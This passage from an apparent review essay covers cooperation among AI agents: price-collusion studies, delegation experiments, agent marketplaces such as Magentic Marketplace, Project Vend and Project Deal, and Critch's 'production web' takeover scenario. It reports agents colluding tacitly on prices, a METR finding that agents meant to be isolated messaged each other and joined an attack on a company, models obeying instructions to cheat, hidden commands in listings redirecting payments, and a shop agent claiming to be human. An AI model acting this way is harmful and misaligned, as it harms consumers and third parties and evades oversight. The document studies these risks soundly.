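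A person might guess the letter A, unlike the private codes that self-play produced in Hanabi. But a preference for M over Q that appears only after two failed encounters is no easier to guess than those codes.

Copies of the same model may also make the same mistakes. If five people misjudge how much fish they can take, some will probably guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Five copies that each overestimate by one ton put the group five tons over the limit.

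Real groups of agents may contain several models. In naming games that mix models from seven families, *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) finds that the stronger model's convention takes over. It explains that all the models favour whichever name is most common in their memory, but larger models favour it more strongly. A person who joined such a group might also adopt that convention, or might keep using another, as the committed agents did.

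Agents may also cooperate when nobody wants them to. Vallinder and Hughes cite agents for rival firms that fix prices together. METR, an independent research institute, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged messages during an evaluation in July 2026, and about 700 joined an attack on an outside company.

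### How closely the societies resemble human ones

In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, eight of eleven models started with contributions close to the human average of about half their tokens. People's contributions typically fall to about 15 per cent by the tenth round, but none of the models came close to that. Contributions rose in seven of the eleven models and fell in only one. The option to punish, which raises contributions among people, lowered them in four of the nine models where he could make the comparison.

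The models tested had to fit on a single consumer graphics card, and larger ones might do better. But *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a benchmark of twenty human data sets on which even the strongest models matched the spread of people's answers only modestly. The smaller models were also sensitive to how the choices were presented. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points.

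The same behaviour can mean different things coming from a language model or a person. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two across 100 rounds. The models generally cooperated more than people did. People cooperated more with a fixed opponent than with changing ones, which is expected if they care about retaliation and reward, while the models cooperated slightly less with a fixed opponent. The paper compares averages without significance tests, but the results suggest that the models' cooperation depends less on what a partner can do in return.

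*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) placed agents in the same networks as the players in an earlier human experiment. As its title indicates, the agents' cooperation resembled the humans' at the group level but not at the individual level. A society like this could predict how much a human group cooperates and still be a poor guide to what happens when one person joins the agents.

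Simulations without people also cannot show how people may change their behaviour when they face a language model. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of models and people, including a 2025 guessing-game experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes. Each player picks a number, and the winner is whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average. Players who expect the others to think further ahead should pick lower numbers. The same people picked significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people.

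To compare mixed groups with AI-only ones, researchers would need to run the same game with people, with agents and with both. Crandall et al. did this for pairs with their algorithm S#, but there seems to be no equivalent for a society of language models. Piatti et al. and Ashery et al. both propose mixed groups as a next step. GovSim could already include human players, because its agents receive all their information and make all their decisions as text.

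## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high together

In tacit collusion, rival sellers keep their prices high by responding to each other's prices, without making an agreement. Tacit collusion by pricing algorithms is the best-measured case of machines cooperating at the expense of people outside the group, because researchers can calculate what the sellers in a simulated market would charge if they competed.

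Many firms already leave pricing to software. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study which found that more than a third of vendors of best-selling items on Amazon had automated their prices by 2015. Older pricing programs mostly follow rules that a person has written. Calvano and colleagues studied what happens when programs work out their own strategies.

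### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

They simulated a market with two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first sells to this share of the customers:

> e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1).

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. If each seller sets its most profitable price given the other's, and neither looks beyond the current period, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92.

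Each seller uses a Q-learning program, which keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price. There are 15 possible prices, and the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds Q(s, a), an estimate of the total profit the seller will earn if it charges price a in situation s and chooses the best prices afterwards. Profits count for 5 per cent less with each period of delay (a discount factor δ of 0.95).

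After each period, the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

> new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α, which is 0.15 in the main experiment, controls the size of the correction. Suppose the cell contains 6, the seller earns 0.32, and the highest value in the next row is 6.2. The new estimate is 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.2 = 6.21, so the cell rises to 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 6.21, or about 6.03.

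The program charges the price with the highest value in its table, except when it picks a price at random to help fill in the table. The probability of a random pick is e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so about two thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 periods, and 2 per cent are after a million.

The training is decentralised, so each program learns only from its own earnings. It is not told to collude and cannot send messages. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended each session once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

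### High prices and the threat behind them

To compare profits across markets, they measured the profit gain:

> profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit gain is 0 per cent under full competition and 100 per cent if the sellers earn as much as a monopolist. In this market, a seller earns about 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. The programs reached an average gain of 85 per cent, or a profit of about 0.32. The gain was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

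When both sellers settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78. According to the demand formula, the two sellers together earn about 0.20 more per period at that price than under competition, and customers lose about 0.27 in consumer surplus, the standard measure of what buyers gain from a purchase. The share of customers who buy anything falls from 94 to 83 per cent.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since programs that had learned badly might also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore let the programs settle, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases the price war ended after five to seven periods.

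Suppose two sellers each charge 1.78 and one cuts its price to 1.62. It earns about 0.355 in that period instead of 0.323. In the next period both charge close to 1.54 and earn about 0.25 each, so the seller that cut its price has already lost more than it gained. In the main experiment, more than 95 per cent of forced cuts were unprofitable once the response was counted.

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation depended on how much the programs valued future profits. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot retaliate, also earned little more than under competition. No programs learned to retaliate permanently. While they were still experimenting, one of them would sooner or later cut its price at random, and permanent retaliation would then have kept both programs' prices low.

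### Language models as price setters

Language models can set prices without a long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in a market like the one above. They instructed each model, in everyday language, to maximise its firm's long-term profit. They gave it every firm's past prices and its own sales, but did not tell it how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer. Two such models quickly arrived at prices well above the competitive level.

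The wording of the instructions affected prices even when it didn't refer to competitors. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit. Another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but prices were higher with the first, and profits were close to a monopolist's. A firm could therefore make collusion more likely by using a phrase that a lawyer would have no reason to question.

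Models given the first version also wrote more about avoiding price wars before they chose a price. To test whether this reasoning affected their choices, Fish and colleagues rewound a session and replaced the model's latest reasoning with a passage from another session that advised against a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the written reasoning alone, because that reasoning might not reflect how the model arrived at its price.

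The result does not seem to depend on one generation of models, since Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of the paper that it also holds for GPT-5.2. That model cooperated reliably with people in Anwar and Georgalos's prisoner's dilemma, and the same behaviour that helped its human partners there would help two sellers keep prices high.

Firms can also collude by avoiding each other's markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models with a lasting memory divided up several markets and specialised, again without talking to each other. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) discusses markets in which the sellers use different language models. When Fish and colleagues paired different kinds of pricing agent, prices also stayed above the competitive level.

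### One machine among human sellers

People also collude in laboratory markets, so high prices set by algorithms are a new problem only if people would have charged less. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) tested this by putting people and Q-learning programs in the same simple market. Each of 60 simulated customers buys one unit from the cheapest seller, paying at most 4, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the customers equally. Production costs nothing and prices are whole numbers. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4.

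The programs learned by self-play and then stopped learning before they met people. Participants knew which sellers were programs but not how the programs chose prices. Each participant played three games, with a 95 per cent chance of another round after each one. These are the average market prices across all three games:

| Sellers | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one machine | 2.61 |
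| Two machines | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one machine | 1.32 |
| One person, two machines | 2.48 |
| Three machines | 2.26 |

Two algorithms kept the price almost at the monopoly level, far above the price two people reached. Replacing only one of the two people with an algorithm did not significantly change the price. With three sellers, algorithms kept prices clearly higher than people did in the first two games, but by the third game the people's price had reached 2.40 and the difference had disappeared.

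The machine's strategy explains much of what happened in the mixed markets. It charges 4 if every seller charged 4 or every seller charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise it charges 1. A person can exploit this by charging 3 when the machine is about to charge 4, then also charging 1 in the next round so that the machine goes back to 4.

Against one machine, undercutting earns the person 180 in the first round and 30 in the second, an average of 105. She would earn more by always charging 4, which brings in 120 a round. Against two machines, undercutting earns her 180 and then 20, an average of 100, while always charging 4 earns 80 because three sellers share the customers. The undercut machines each earn nothing in the first round and 20 in the second.

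People only partly followed these incentives. Werner estimates that in the last game 61 per cent of participants cooperated with a single machine and 29 per cent undercut it. With two machines, 48 per cent cooperated and 29 per cent undercut them in the most profitable way. Another 22 per cent always charged 1, which earns an average of only 40 a round.

Prices were lowest when two people faced one machine. To keep the price at 4, both people had to charge 4 along with the machine. If either charged less, the machine cut its price to 1 and returned to 4 only after both people had also charged 1. Most groups never managed this and stayed at the competitive price. The difference from groups of three human sellers is only weakly significant (p = 0.07), and there were just seven independent groups of each kind.

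A more forgiving machine had the opposite effect in *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021). The markets also had three sellers, but each seller could choose only a high or a low price. The machine started with the high price, then chose it with a probability equal to the share of its two human rivals that had just done so. If one of them had charged the high price, the machine chose it half the time.

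In the third and last game, sellers in markets with this machine chose the high price 51 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent in markets with three people. These participants knew only that there was a 50 per cent chance of a machine in their market. Among participants who knew whether there was one, the rates were 38 per cent with the machine and 28 per cent without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

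The two experiments differ in both the machine's strategy and the number of possible prices, so it isn't certain why their results differ. It is probably because Normann and Sternberg's machine rewarded a person who tried to raise prices alone, while Werner's required everyone to raise them at the same time. Harsher punishment does not seem to keep prices higher. Werner also tested machines that people could not exploit and that punished for longer. When two of these machines faced one person, prices were lower than with the simpler machines, perhaps because people found the strategy harder to work out.

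Firms also have to want such an algorithm. In Normann and Sternberg's markets, the algorithm raised profits overall, but its owner earned less than the two rivals, who could undercut it. Each firm would therefore prefer a competitor to adopt it first. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to hand over their pricing to an algorithm that colludes well with copies of itself. They delegated between 45 and 86 per cent of decisions, and delegated more when they could override the algorithm. Yet prices were lower than when two people set them by hand. The paper concludes that the algorithm may even increase competition if people keep control.

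### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for an effect of pricing software on real customers. The software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but there was no record of which stations had adopted it, so they tested each station's pricing for sudden, lasting changes of the kind the software would produce. Most of the changes they found came around the time the software became widely available.

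A local change in demand could have affected a station's pricing, its margin (the difference between its price and its costs), and the decision to adopt a pricing algorithm. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption at a chain's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations, since headquarters are less likely to respond to conditions at one site.

After stations adopted pricing software, margins rose only at those with local competitors. Assad and colleagues reported in their 2020 working paper that in markets with two stations, margins did not change if one station adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent if both did. The 28 per cent applies to the margin, not the price of petrol, so a margin of 10 cents a litre would become 12.8 cents. The pattern resembles Werner's markets with two sellers, where one machine made little difference to the price but two raised it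 sharply.

This result also counts against the idea that the software simply predicts demand better, because better predictions should also help a station with no competitor nearby, or one that adopts the software alone. But the researchers could not see the programs themselves. Clark and Ershov's (2023) summary, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discusses collusion among firms that adopt software from the same supplier. In that case, the coordination could come from the supplier rather than from trial and error between rival programs.

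### Objections to the simulations

Critics of the Q-learning studies point out that training takes unrealistically long. At one common setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 periods, or about eight years if each period lasts five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier and that firms can train programs in a simulation first.

The second part of this reply has a weakness also seen in Hanabi, which is that programs trained together can do badly with new partners. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with partners from other sessions, the average profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. The new pairs adapted in less than a tenth of the original training time, though they reached a somewhat lower level of profit. If each period lasted five minutes, adapting could still take several months. The objection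 is much weaker for language models, which reach high prices quickly without such training.

Results may also depend on the settings researchers choose. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which experimentation fades, and the gain stayed between 70 and 90 per cent, so the result for two sellers is hard to dismiss as an accident of tuning. The result is less secure for larger markets. In Werner's simulations with three sellers, 53 per cent of the programs learned to charge the competitive price across a similar range of settings. Werner argues that firms would pick the best-performing programs, and these colluded more often. Collusion also weakened when a competitor entered and left the market at random, with a gain of less than 60 per cent.

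Another objection is that the programs may charge high prices by mistake. In an older simulation of firms choosing how much to produce, which Calvano and colleagues discuss, Q-learning programs kept prices high even when they had no memory and could not punish anyone. That looks like a failure to learn, and a firm would probably replace such a program once a rival exploited it. The best evidence against this objection comes from the forced price cuts, which showed that undercutting was usually unprofitable. In Werner's simulations, the programs' strategies made undercutting unprofitable in 81 per cent of runs with two sellers and 63 per cent with three, so mistakes may still explain some of the high prices.

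### What the law covers

Competition policy typically targets explicit agreements between rivals, as Calvano and colleagues noted in 2020. Programs that learn to collude by watching prices leave no evidence of an agreement, and their owners may never have wanted one. The US Department of Justice nevertheless expects firms to understand the software they use. In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior criminal antitrust official, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The speech suggests that a firm may have to explain how its software sets prices, although a speech can't make high prices illegal where there is no agreement.

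Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities and courts could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which is impossible with a human manager. The test would also need the rival's program, because the rematching experiment shows that a program that colludes with the competitor it learned alongside may look fairly competitive when paired with any other.

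## AI agents that bargain and trade on people's behalf

A pricing program acts for a seller, and its customers are usually people. Software can also act for both sides of a deal. If two people each send an agent to settle the price of a used bicycle, only the agents negotiate, but each person has instructed one of them and will pay or receive the agreed price. Economists call each of these people a principal.

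When AI agents negotiate only with each other, the system is AI-only, but unlike in centralised training, nobody controls all the agents. Each person instructs their own agent, usually without knowing what instructions the others have given, so people's habits and expectations still affect the negotiation. They may have to decide everything in advance, whereas someone who bargains for herself can change her mind after every offer.

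### Delegating in a group game

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* tests how delegating decisions to artificial agents affects cooperation. Six players start with 40 tokens each, and in each of ten rounds every player can put 0, 2 or 4 tokens into a common account. If the group doesn't reach the target of 120 tokens, it has a 90 per cent chance of losing everything.

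An equal share is 20 tokens. Suppose five players pay their share. If the sixth does too, she keeps 20 tokens. If she pays nothing, the account stops at 100 and her 40 tokens are worth only 4 on average. Paying is therefore in her own interest, unless she expects the others to pay her share.

| Who made the contributions | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 (67%) |
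| Six agents that participants chose from a list | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Six agents that participants programmed | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people and three programmed agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |

The list contained five agents labelled only with letters. Three gave the same amount every round, and two reacted to what the others gave in the previous round. Participants who programmed an agent set its first contribution, a threshold, and what it should give when the others' total was above, at or below that threshold. About 41 per cent wrote agents that gave more when the others gave too little, 31 per cent wrote agents that always gave 2, and 8 per cent wrote agents that never gave anything.

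The paper suggests that agents work as commitment devices. A person may start by paying her share, then feel betrayed and stop when others pay less, whereas an agent keeps to its plan. The machine may not be essential, however. The paper cites an experiment by de Melo and colleagues in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through a programmed agent, but they were just as fair when they wrote down in advance what they would do in every situation.

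Groups made up entirely of agents reached the target more often than groups of people (20 of 23, compared with 8 of 12), but the difference may be due to chance. In a standard test, a difference this large would arise by luck about one time in five (p ≈ 0.2). Payoffs also varied more between participants when agents played. Adding three agents to three people brought almost no improvement, even though the researchers had taken those agents from groups that succeeded. Most participants who had delegated said they would rather play themselves next time.

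### Instructions that leave the cheating to the machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that people can become more dishonest when they delegate a task to AI. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it.

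| How the report was made | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Participant reported the rolls | 95% |
| Participant wrote a rule for each possible roll | 75% |
| Participant chose example data to train the program | 50% |
| Participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

To cheat with rules, a participant has to spell out the lie, with something like "if the die shows 1, report 6", but turning a dial towards profit doesn't require this. The results were nearly the same in a second study, where people could choose whether to delegate.

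In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. In the die-roll task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not clearly ask machines for more of it. Human agents followed roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing, whereas the language models followed about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in a task about tax evasion. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the participant's message reduced the models' compliance most. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now out of date, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

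Both papers can be right because their tasks reward different behavior. A false die report earns money regardless of what anyone else does, and the experimenters bear the cost. In the group game, a stingy agent can cost its own principal nearly everything. The group game also gives players many chances to react badly to one another, and delegation removes these. Nobody reacts to anyone in the die-roll task, and Köbis and colleagues point out that their tasks have no social component.

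The form of instruction probably matters too. Players in the group game had to pick or write an explicit rule, the kind of delegation that reduced honesty least. That kind still reduced honesty by about 20 percentage points, so the form of instruction can't be the whole explanation. A useful experiment, which neither study ran, would give players of the group game a dial running from group success to personal profit.

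Delegation may also have little effect on outcomes. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) found that people who could secretly delegate decisions to a language model did so 41 per cent of the time, yet average payoffs barely changed. Bargaining may bring out more selfishness. The 2022 paper cites several studies in which people programmed negotiating or trading agents to act more selfishly than people do when they deal with each other directly.

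### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that Microsoft researchers built for AI agents that trade on people's behalf. In the larger version, 100 customer agents search among 300 business agents for a meal or a building contractor. They ask questions, receive proposals and pay. The customers, businesses and money are all invented.

A customer's payoff is the value of a purchase minus its price. The value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants, or zero if the purchase lacks even one required item or feature. For example, suppose a meal costs $20 on average and the customer also needs parking. A meal at a restaurant with parking is worth $40, so buying it for $18 gives a payoff of $22. Paying $15 at a restaurant without parking gives a loss of $15.

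When the program gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total payoff for customers. With an ordinary search, the leading companies' models did less well, but still beat a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored features such as parking. When the list of results grew from 3 businesses to 100, the customers' total payoff fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it may be capable of better results.

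Most agents contacted only a few businesses and usually accepted the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. The mildest case fell below that range, with GPT-4.1 choosing the first contractor's proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. Even so, a business facing such customers might earn more by replying faster than by improving what it sells.

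The researchers also let businesses put false awards, scare stories about competitors or hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune, but hidden commands often made GPT-4o and two smaller models send all payments to the dishonest business. Yet GPT-4o coped best with long lists, so a newer or larger model was not better at everything.

Bansal and colleagues recommend that agents assist people instead of replacing them, especially when the stakes are high. The experiment gives reasons for caution, but it had no human participants, so it didn't test this advice. People also get tired of long lists and fall for false awards.

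### A shop run by Claude

In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real customers in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock and set the prices. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. People did the buying, so this was a mixed population in which only the seller had an agent.

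The shop that an AI agent ran in Anthropic's *Project Vend* lost money at first. Employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. According to the project's second report (2025), newer models did much better, and the business expanded to New York and London and rarely lost money in a week. But Anthropic had also given the agent better tools and told it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, so the improvement doesn't show how much better the newer models were.

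Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to make the shopkeeper agent more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots.

Some mistakes could have had legal consequences. Until an employee warned them, the two agents were ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered months later, a type of contract US law has banned since 1958. The shopkeeper offered another employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. People had to approve every purchase from suppliers, deliver the goods, fill the shelves and step in when customers tricked the agents.

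### Claude trading for employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. The participants were 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted offers and haggled in ordinary language, and nobody could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

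Four versions of the market ran in parallel. The only one that counted used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, for everyone. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

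The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, where 4 was perfectly fair, compared with 4.05 among people with the stronger agent. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by sellers who gave those instructions.

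A buyer saves what the seller loses, so the price advantage would largely cancel out if everyone switched from Haiku to Opus. Each person still has a reason to switch. It is hard to say how long such an advantage would last outside the office, because the participants were volunteers from one AI company trading with colleagues, and no agent had a reason to deceive the others as a dishonest business might.

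The agents also made mistakes that a quick question would have prevented. One bought the person it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and another, writing as if it were a person, chatted about moving house. Anthropic says that trading without any human approval is not how it thinks people should use agents in practice.

### Agent markets by accident or by design

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose comparing markets of AI agents by their origin and their permeability. A market can be designed deliberately or emerge as people adopt agents. Its permeability is how much events inside it can affect the human economy, and vice versa. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless the current course changes.

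They do not classify the trials above, but the framework fits them fairly well.

| Market | Origin | What passes into the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation experiments | Designed | Small payments to participants |
| Magentic Marketplace | Designed | No money or goods |
| Project Vend | Designed | Real sales and losses, with a person approving purchases |
| Project Deal, the version that counted | Designed | Goods and gift cards, after trading ended |
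| Project Deal, the other three versions | Designed | No money or goods |
| Shopping agents with access to payments | Mostly unplanned | Ordinary purchases, sometimes up to a spending limit |

When a market for AI agents is connected to the human economy, problems in that market can spread to the wider economy. Tomašev and colleagues compare this risk to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. They suggest that agents could trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. A completely sealed market would be useless, however, because nobody outside it could benefit from it.

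Permeability also depends on many actors. A bank that keeps agents away from its accounts does little to contain a crash if its competitors let them in, and it may lose customers by being careful. This makes containment a social dilemma among the people and firms that own the agents.

Inequality is a more immediate concern, and Project Deal provides evidence for it. Tomašev and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They expect these differences to matter more as agents negotiate far more often than people could, because small advantages would add up.

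### How much agents buy

Shopping agents belong in the last row of the table, and their purchases are growing quickly from almost nothing. In December 2025, the card company Visa reported only "hundreds" of purchases started by agents in controlled trials, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. In late 2025, the research firm Forrester held that truly agentic payments, which would have to start and finish without explicit human involvement, did not yet exist (Vorniceanu, 2026, *The road to agentic commerce*).

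In the most recent figures, from November 2026, Inc. Russia (2026) reports that daily spending through an agent wallet from the payment company Stripe grew almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November. Travel made up more than 40 per cent of it. Stripe has not published the amounts, so the growth could be from a very small base. The same article says that agents placed only about 500 of Uber's roughly 320 million trips and orders in the last week of October. *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that Mastercard's chief executive described agent transaction volumes as not yet significant, though rising every week.

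There is no reliable dollar total for trade by AI agents. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US retail purchases from start to finish in 2026. But the sales figures Digiday prints grow by about 11 per cent a year until 2028 and then jump more than a thousandfold by 2030, which suggests a mistake in the units.

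In a survey that Digiday quotes, 67 per cent of consumers said they would be unlikely to let an agent buy something without review, and 31 per cent said they would be likely to. Companies are also limiting what agents can do. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, and Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent from its site. *From loan calls to checkout, fintechs put AI at the core* (Kawale, 2026) reports that in India the payment firm Cashfree has introduced a wallet that lets agents pay bills within a budget without seeing the user's bank details. Responsibility for agents' mistakes is less settled. Inc. Russia reports that the US bank Wells Fargo has introduced terms that make customers responsible for what their authorised agents do.

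These are all purchases for a human client, and the agent typically pays at an ordinary shop's checkout without bargaining with another agent. Mastercard treats payments between machines as a separate kind of trade, such as when one agent pays another for data or computing time. The Paypers gives no volume for this trade, and no reliable public figure seems to exist. Producing one would first require deciding how to count an agent that pays another for a price search while booking its client's flight.

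## The argument that machine cooperation could lead to an economy without people

Some AI safety researchers worry that if automated firms deal mainly with each other, they might eventually meet all their own needs, leaving people with nothing to offer them. The computer scientist Andrew Critch has done much to develop this argument, first in his 2020 report with David Krueger and then in two online essays.

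### The argument in steps

Critch and Krueger use the term "economic displacement" for a future in which AI systems have taken over so much of the economy that most people have no power to bid for humanity's survival. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems gradually replace human workers, until automated firms carry out most trade and consumption. Critch and Krueger call this bleak, but not yet a threat to survival.
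2. Some firms operate entirely without people. Idealistic founders might set them up to make finance or supply chains more efficient or transparent.
3. Such firms move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply raw materials to automated firms in other industries.
4. Some combination of these firms becomes able to sustain and expand itself without people, who then lose the influence that trade had given them.
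5. The firms' use of resources and their waste endanger people, unless the leading firms coordinate to protect the environment and provide something like social assistance.
6. No single person or organisation created this economy, so nobody is responsible for making it safe.

The fourth step turns unemployment into a threat to human survival, because until then the firms still need something from people and have a reason to keep them alive and reasonably content.

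Critch made the link to cooperation research in November 2020, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He scored ten fields by how much they help to prevent AI catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10, compared with 8 for interpretability, which aims to make AI systems' reasoning understandable to people. He expected companies to use multi-agent learning mostly to deploy fleets of machines that interact rapidly. He thought research on cooperation between separately trained agents was the most promising part of the field, but that even this work could help machines cooperate in ways that exclude people.

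Critch describes the scores as entirely subjective. He gave preference learning, which teaches machines what people want, only 1 out of 10 because he expected it mainly to help companies release products sooner. So the low score for multi-agent learning isn't purely a judgement about cooperation.

### The production web

In 2021, Critch turned the argument into a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Several companies start selling software that recommends better management decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost their entire job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade with each other. New manufacturers with robots that can build almost anything join them. Within a few years, most of these firms retire their human workers with generous packages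 and replace them with software and robots.

Critch calls this network the production web. Its firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. People enjoy very cheap goods, so it is hard to argue in court that the firms harm consumers. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or just keeping them satisfied. By the time everyone sees the danger, people depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut them down. The firms then deplete or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

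In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and the others have to follow or lose importance. All three versions end the same way, and Critch argues that competition can drive the process whichever jobs go first and whichever firms lead. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. He therefore thinks that fixing or shutting down a single firm would not be enough, and he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

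The three versions illustrate this idea but aren't evidence for it, since Critch wrote the same ending for each. In the online discussion that followed, he gave two personal estimates: a 10 per cent or higher chance of human extinction this century through a race in which two or more cultures give up control of their technology, and no more than about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single AI system or group.

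### Why firms might choose machines over people

Critch and Krueger give three reasons why a person might lose a role to a machine: she may be too slow, she may make worse decisions, and, unlike a program, she can't produce a record of her mind's workings for others to inspect. They illustrate the process with Alice, a small-business owner who writes a blog to attract customers. Her competitors hire companies that specialize in improving search rankings, so she lets one choose her layout, then her headlines, and finally write every post, although nobody set out to replace her.

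AI systems can exclude even a reliable person if they can't verify that she is reliable. In a short repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation may be worthwhile only if there is at least a 0.5 chance that the partner is a conditional cooperator. Suppose a trading program estimates this chance at 0.4 for a human stranger and 0.99 for another program whose code it has checked. It would cooperate with the other program but not with the stranger, even if she would have kept her word.

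But machines don't always have this advantage. A neural network's code reveals little about what it will do, owners may keep their programs secret, and the program someone inspected may not be the one running. Machines that learned separately can also fail to cooperate, as Hanabi agents and pricing programs did when researchers gave them new partners. The advantage is probably greatest among copies of one model, or among firms that agree on a way to check each other's software.

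### Programs that can read each other

Program equilibrium, a concept from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, shows how much readable code can change a game. Two players each submit a program to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. The payoffs are the same as in the repeated version, with 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection.

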